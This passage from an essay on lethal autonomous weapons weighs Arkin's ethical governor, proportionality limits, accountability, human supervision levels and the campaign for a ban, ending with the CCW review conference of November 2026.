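The program's search also leaves out timing. A convoy will usually move on, and a few minutes' delay might have put the taxi out of danger. Arkin counts the ability to wait among a robot's advantages, yet the pseudocode has no step for waiting once the program finds an acceptable shot. The governor doesn't look for a different target either. Schmitt illustrates that choice with an attacker who wants to cut the enemy's electricity and must strike transmission lines rather than substations if that would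 achieve the same result with less danger to civilians.

Sharkey said that Arkin was researching neither distinction nor proportionality. That is too strong for the easy problem, because Arkin's team wrote a search procedure and ran it in simulation, even if the procedure needs repair. The statement is fair for the hard problem, where people supply the judgement as a score and a table, and the team did not study how they should arrive at either.

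### Can people set the limit in advance?

Schmitt thinks people can do much of the weighing. He argues that many autonomous weapons, like rifles, are lawful weapons that soldiers can use unlawfully. A robot that cannot judge proportionality is therefore not illegal in itself, but anyone who sends it where its attacks are likely to cause excessive harm breaks the rule. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, likewise thinks the question is how best to regulate the weapons' use.

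This works well for a short mission over empty sea, where a commander can foresee nearly everything the weapon will encounter, but less well for a drone that circles over a city for hours, because the commander would have to foresee things like a passing school bus.

For harder missions, Schmitt starts from the set procedure that armed forces already use to estimate civilian harm. It covers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. He sees no reason why a robot could not do this about as reliably. The procedure determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer then judges whether the attack is proportionate by weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. Arkin's table departs from this practice because, as the expected harm rises, the prototype only checks whether the target's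 score is high enough and does not refer the decision to a more senior person.

Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely in the near future to make "robust assessments of a strike's likely military advantage". He proposed that people set a limit beforehand, for example that destroying a tank may cause at most X civilian casualties. Operators could change X as the war developed. The robot could also adjust it, accepting more harm to destroy a tank in a concentration than a lone tank, and more for a tank heading towards the front than for one driving away. Because a target's value depends so much on context, he said the starting limit must be "very conservative".

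Human Rights Watch and Schmitt both quote the same Red Cross commentary, which allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". Human Rights Watch concludes that the proportionality test needs a human mind, while Schmitt concludes that a commander has room to settle on a figure. Schmitt is right that a broad margin makes the task easier in one respect, since there is no single correct number to find. But the margin may not cover a figure that a commander sets for every tank before any tank has been seen.

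A truly conservative figure may also be very low. Suppose that a commander would accept three civilian deaths to destroy a tank that is shelling friendly troops, one death if the tank is driving away, and none if its side is about to agree to a ceasefire. If a single limit must never allow excessive harm in any of these cases, it has to satisfy:

X ≤ min(3, 1, 0) = 0

The robot would then pass up lawful attacks on the first tank. Its software could probably detect when the tank is firing and raise the limit. Recognising that a ceasefire is close would be harder, and a robot that raises its limit without knowing this could kill three people to destroy a tank that no longer matters.

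Limits on civilian deaths per target also add up. A limit of two deaths per tank allows a hundred deaths for fifty tanks, and perhaps nobody has judged whether destroying all fifty is worth that. Schmitt himself notes that an attack on a command post gains less when the enemy is close to defeat than it would have earlier in the war. Destroying the fiftieth tank of a beaten army would likewise gain less than destroying the first. A cap on deaths for the whole mission would help, though somebody would have to choose that number too.

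Anderson and Waxman are more cautious in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They call the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage "apples and oranges", and say that people can recognise grossly excessive harm but have no accepted formula for other cases. For early weapons, they suggest a hard rule that the weapon must hold fire or ask an operator for approval if it detects any human within a set distance of the target.

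That amounts to setting X at zero. If nobody is near the target, there are no deaths to weigh, and the weapon does not have to tell civilians from soldiers. The rule would suit strikes on unattended radars or the undersea combat between machines that Anderson and Waxman mention. It would be little use against infantry, and it could fail if the sensors missed people indoors.

The hard rule also avoids one of Sparrow's objections. He argues that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to identify which cases are difficult enough to need a person. Detecting a human within 200 metres takes no ethical judgement, so the weapon can at least detect when to refer the decision to a person.

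Sparrow's other objection, that a weapon loses much of its military value if it has to contact its operators, is harder to avoid. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted one. Schmitt's adjustable limits depend on the same link, since operators can't change the limit on a robot they can't reach. The commander's figure is probably still sound an hour after launch, but after a week without contact the robot may be killing civilians for a hill that its own side has abandoned. This seems to me a more serious problem than choosing the original figure, and the obvious remedy is to make the permission to attack expire quickly.

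### Learning from commanders

Anderson and Waxman also suggest that a machine could learn from examples of how people have judged proportionality. Some military lawyers already work similarly, comparing a proposed strike with earlier ones. At the time, Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were "a long way off" from a system that could make such judgments among many civilians.

Language models have made it more plausible that a machine could weigh civilian deaths against military gain. A general-purpose model can read a written account of a planned strike, set out the considerations on each side and give a verdict with reasons. Human Rights Watch objected that nobody could reduce such value judgements to a "simple algorithm", but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing is not one. Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer judging military advantage without human-level general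 intelligence, but that requirement is much less reassuring now than it was in 2016. A model would still need current information about both sides' forces and plans, which a drone out of contact with headquarters would not have.

The model's proportionality judgments would be hard to test because they have no answer key, whereas an examiner can often find out whether a man was a soldier. If six of ten experienced officers approved a strike and four refused, a model that refused would agree with the minority, who may be just as reasonable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* checks attacks for a specific military objective, which is an easier task. A proportionality test could catch a model that approves a grossly excessive strike or changes its verdict when the question is reworded. In less clear cases, it would mostly measure whether the model agrees with the officers who set the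 test.

Training on past decisions has the same weakness. If commanders routinely undervalued civilian lives, a model trained on their approvals would too, and its agreement with them would look like success.

Arkin wants to judge robots by comparing them with soldiers. He calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thinks scientists should use technology to reduce it. His team also expected the governor to consider more options before firing than a typical soldier would. That is believable for the easy problem, since no soldier under fire will compare hundreds of release positions. But a human commander could use the same search as advice and still make the decision. For the hard problem, Arkin's comparison lacks evidence, because the survey of troops in Iraq did not measure how well commanders weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

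Sparrow rejects the comparison itself. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he writes, it is no defence that other soldiers typically kill three. His argument is strongest for attacks on civilians and for carelessness, but weaker for proportionality, because the law already accepts some foreseen civilian deaths and a method that reliably reduced them would have much in its favour.

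Better results might not satisfy every critic. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller answers critics who accuse him of too much optimism about technology, and treats the comparison between humans and machines separately from the nature of humanitarian law. Even if a machine gave the same answers as good commanders, the law might still require a person to consider the lives at stake before each attack. If it does, the planners who gave the convoy a score of 2 did not meet that duty towards the people in the taxi, because none of them knew the taxi would be there.

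## Should such weapons be banned or studied first?

In 2013 Arkin and the campaigners both wanted states not to deploy new autonomous weapons. Arkin wanted a pause that could end once research showed the weapons would spare civilians, while the campaigners wanted a permanent ban, partly because of objections that better software would not resolve.

ICRAC had taken up the cause first. At a workshop it held in Berlin in 2010, most participants backed a statement that machines must not decide on the use of force and that a person must answer for every such decision. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School (IHRC) published *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 and called for an absolute ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. Within about a year it had 51 member organisations in 24 countries.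 Also in 2013, more than 270 roboticists, AI experts and other scientists declared in a public letter that "decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines". *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), also by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, sets out the campaigners' case as replies to twelve objections.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC accept that the law can already hold the obvious culprits responsible. A programmer who builds a robot to commit war crimes is liable, and so is a commander who knowingly sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town. The two groups worry more about a robot that is designed to obey the law but unexpectedly kills people any reasonable soldier would have spared.

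In that case, the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack is hard to prove, because the accused must have known that the attack would cause excessive harm. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them, and they cannot punish a robot afterwards. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but American courts generally do not hold defence contractors liable, and few families in a war zone can afford a lawsuit.

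Arkin replied that the question of responsibility is the same for a robot as for any other weapon, and that a human must always be responsible. He listed scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers among those who might have to answer. His governor does not authorise an attack until someone has assumed responsibility for it.

That gives investigators a name, but it does not make the named person guilty. Suppose an officer accepts responsibility for a drone and launches it over a field that is empty of civilians, according to good intelligence. If the software then mistakes a farmer for a gunner, a court would struggle to convict the officer for failing to foresee it. States could agree to hold the officer liable anyway, though that would punish someone for bad luck. They could instead agree to pay compensation for every unlawful killing by their robots. This would help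 the families without anyone having to be found guilty, but it would do less to satisfy people who think killers should go to prison.

This gap already exists with human soldiers, whose honest mistakes are usually not war crimes. The outdated intelligence behind the Minab school strike may turn out to be the fault of many people, none of whom committed a crime. Robots would widen the gap mainly where they make gross errors. A soldier who shoots someone he can see is a child may face a court martial. If a robot does it, prosecutors have to look for negligence among the people who programmed and tested it, perhaps years earlier. The objection would therefore be much weaker against a robot that erred only where careful soldiers also err, but nobody has yet shown that such a robot exists.

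### Compassion and rage

Arkin counts a robot's lack of emotion as an advantage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that emotion also stops people from killing. They cite S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army officer who interviewed soldiers in the Second World War and reported that usually only 15 to 20 per cent of them fired at the enemy. They write that it is reasonable to assume soldiers feel even more reluctant to kill civilians or the wounded.

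Marshall's figure is weak evidence. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data for it. Even if the figure is right, it describes reluctance to shoot armed enemies, and applying it to civilians is an assumption.

Arkin argues that human emotions can also lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Troops who have lost friends want revenge, and some soldiers are frustrated or enjoy the power of killing. When people tell him that war is an inherently human endeavour, he answers that atrocities are too. The survey of troops in Iraq partly supports him, since it linked anger to the mistreatment of civilians.

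Both accounts describe real soldiers. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare the unlawful killings that anger caused with those that pity prevented, but armies keep no record of shots soldiers decided not to fire.

The campaigners have a better argument about criminal orders. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who tells them to fire on their own people, but a leader with an army of robots would not face that risk. The ethical governor would not help, because it enforces whatever rules its owners store in it. Changing its long-term prohibitions takes two keys, but a regime that plans a massacre holds both. Arkin's comparison of robots and humans includes soldiers who break lawful rules but omits those who refuse unlawful orders.

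### More wars and more owners

Arkin wants robots to reduce the civilian deaths in a war. His critics also ask how many wars there will be. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may be quicker to fight, and a UN resolution of November 2025, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), names a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers. (The campaign now goes by the shorter name.)

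Suppose that robots cut the civilian deaths in an average war by 30%. The benefit disappears if the number of similar wars rises by:

1 / (1 − 0.3) − 1 = 0.43

So 43% more wars would cancel it. Nobody has a good estimate of either number.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC weaken this objection when they write elsewhere that armed drones already protect soldiers about as well as autonomous weapons would, while leaving a person to make the final decision to fire. If that is right, drones already create much of the temptation to start wars. Autonomy would still add to it by letting a country field more aircraft than it has pilots. Autonomous weapons would also act faster, and the two groups fear that conflicts between such machines could escalate out of control.

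The critics also doubt that armies would keep the weapons to the narrow missions Arkin has in mind. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated military target in the desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas. This is a serious problem for bounded morality, because the commander who sets a robot's kill zone may be tempted to use the robot outside those narrow missions. Repressive governments and armed groups might also acquire the robots and remove the original programmers' restraints.

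But a ban may not stop countries that refuse to join it. In 2008, 107 states adopted a convention prohibiting cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine stayed out, and both have used them in their current war. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, and that the stigma restrains even some countries that never sign. They also cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed to before any army had begun to deploy them. Blinding lasers were probably easier to give up, since armies had many other ways to disable an enemy.

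Arkin thought that a ban on autonomous weapons "seems unenforceable even if enacted", and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. The campaigners answer that a total ban is easier to enforce than a set of restrictions, since nobody has to investigate whether a particular use was allowed. This is true of landmines, which an inspector can recognise. But the only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be its software. An inspector who finds the wreckage would still have to prove that nobody approved the attack.

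### What Arkin wanted instead

Arkin's position on policy was more cautious than his reputation as the defender of killer robots suggests. In 2013 he supported a call by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for a moratorium. The pause was meant to ensure that the technology met international standards before anyone considered deploying it. Arkin also wrote that he was "not averse to the outright banning" of the weapons, although he thought a ban was premature.

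Arkin was more exact about his conditions in 2015, when he said he would accept a ban if the goal of reducing civilian casualties proved unachievable. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers achieved that goal. After that, he wanted states to regulate the weapons and introduce them gradually.

Arkin's main objection to a ban before the research was done was that it might cost civilian lives. He accused Human Rights Watch of contradicting itself, because in 2003 it had treated the use of precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative. He suggested that autonomous weapons might in effect be "mobile precision-guided munitions", to which the same moral argument would apply.

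The comparison only partly works because a guided bomb is more likely to hit a target that a person has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself. More accurate aim doesn't protect people who are wrongly chosen as targets. Still, if tests showed that robots chose targets better than soldiers do, the reasoning Human Rights Watch applied to guided bombs would count in favour of the robots.

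Human Rights Watch and IHRC think this is unlikely, but they would oppose the weapons even then. They argue that handing life-and-death decisions to machines disturbs people across cultures, and that this should "trump any arguable benefits". As evidence, they cite a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68% of those with a view opposed the weapons, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel. The survey shows that many people were uneasy. It doesn't show whether they would still object if they believed the robots would kill fewer civilians, in which case the moral objection would have to be enough by itself.

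Arkin's moratorium would be no easier to enforce than a ban, since inspectors would still have to tell apart drones that look identical. He did not say who would judge whether the research had succeeded, or by what test. A freeze on "development" is also hard to reconcile with a call for more research, because researchers would eventually have to build a weapon to test it. The campaigners feared that by then governments would have invested too much to stop.

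Human Rights Watch and IHRC also proposed national moratoria, as a first step towards a ban, so in 2014 a government could have satisfied both sides for the time being by announcing one. The two sides disagreed about how it should end. Good test results could open the way to deployment under a moratorium, whereas under a ban supporters of the weapons would first have to persuade other countries to change a treaty.

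### Debates in public, and a third option

Arkin and Sharkey both spoke at the Red Cross meeting of March 2014. Siegel (2014) reported in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* that their debate at the UN in Geneva on 13 May opened a four-day meeting on autonomous weapons. Countries held that meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In December 2015, the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a written debate between Arkin and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch.

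By then both sides agreed that existing machines were not fit to choose human targets among civilians, that diplomats should deal with the question before armies settled it, and that a person must be responsible. Arkin even described meaningful human control, the demand that a person keep real judgement over each attack, as "something everyone wants".

They meant different things by it. Arkin proposed to secure control with an override that lets a person stop the robot while it is operating. Sharkey's subject at the Red Cross meeting was human supervision of weapons, and he distinguished five levels:

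1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Arkin's override would satisfy level 4, in which the attack goes ahead even if the supervisor is distracted. Sharkey wanted level 1, in which a person understands the situation and has time to think about it. He was willing to consider level 2 if the person deliberated over the suggestions. He rejected level 3 because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it.

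Sharkey's proposal exposes a weakness in Arkin's main comparison. Arkin compares autonomous robots with soldiers who lack such machines, but a person can use most of the same technology. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is in no danger, so they can wait, and they can view images from better sensors on a screen. Engineers could even place the governor between a human trigger and the weapon, where it would block unlawful shots by an angry operator. Arkin welcomed the idea of ethical advisory systems for soldiers.

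Suppose that an operator wrongly approves one in ten unlawful attacks, and that the governor misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Together, the operator and the governor let through one in fifty, far fewer than either would alone. But if the operator relies on the governor and stops checking, one in five gets through, twice as many as with an operator and no governor. Automation bias could therefore make a useful safeguard harmful, so Sharkey's insistence on real deliberation is essential to his proposal.

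Supervision also leaves some human failings in place. Arkin noted that abuses occur with Predator and Reaper drones even though a human operator is directly in charge. Operators in a distant trailer can still fit what they see into a story they already believe. Supervision takes time, and it fails if an enemy jams the radio link.

Jammed communication links and the lack of time for a human to decide are mainly military reasons for autonomy. Arkin's case was humanitarian, so he needed to show that an autonomous robot with a governor would spare more civilians than a person operating the same robot and governor, but his simulations did not test this.

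### From a total ban to human control

The campaign's demand has changed since 2013, though less than it may appear. Human Rights Watch and IHRC already defined the weapons they wanted to ban as those that select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement". In 2019 the campaign proposed a treaty with a general duty to keep meaningful human control. The treaty would ban weapons that cannot be used with such control and those that use sensors to target people, and regulate the rest.

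The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes the campaign's policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". The site still carries a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots". The two demands are compatible if the treaty bans some weapons and regulates others. A country could then keep an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, which an absolute ban might forbid. This brings the campaign closer to Arkin's advice to regulate, but he would allow robots to attack people if they did so more lawfully than soldiers do, and the campaign would not.

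Most governments now support some kind of action. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree a binding treaty by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. The General Assembly has since passed resolutions on the subject by large margins:

- In December 2024, 166 countries voted in favour, 3 voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).
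- In December 2025, the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates a similar total in favour in October 2026. These resolutions do not oblige anyone to give up a weapon. The CCW could produce binding rules, but its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

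### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW talks made some progress in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the Red Cross warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

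*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the plan was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it would be binding.

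The conference president, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement. He told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the coming talks should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows if they are regulated. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". Her view seems more accurate, since Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

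American policy has long relied on internal review. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any class of autonomous weapon outright, and senior officials can approve new ones. Arkin called the original directive "tantamount to a quasi-moratorium", but that overstated the restriction even then, because the review could allow the deployment that a moratorium would stop.

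Governments have not adopted Arkin's international moratorium either. Ukraine sent drone swarms into battle before anyone had run the kind of comparison with soldiers that he wanted first. This supports the campaigners' warning that armies would not wait for the research, although a ban would not have stopped Russia if it had refused to sign.

Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW, and Løvold thinks they will have to. In Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that such a move depends on what the next two years of talks produce. His model is the Oslo Process, in which willing governments negotiated the cluster munitions convention outside the UN. Such an agreement would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
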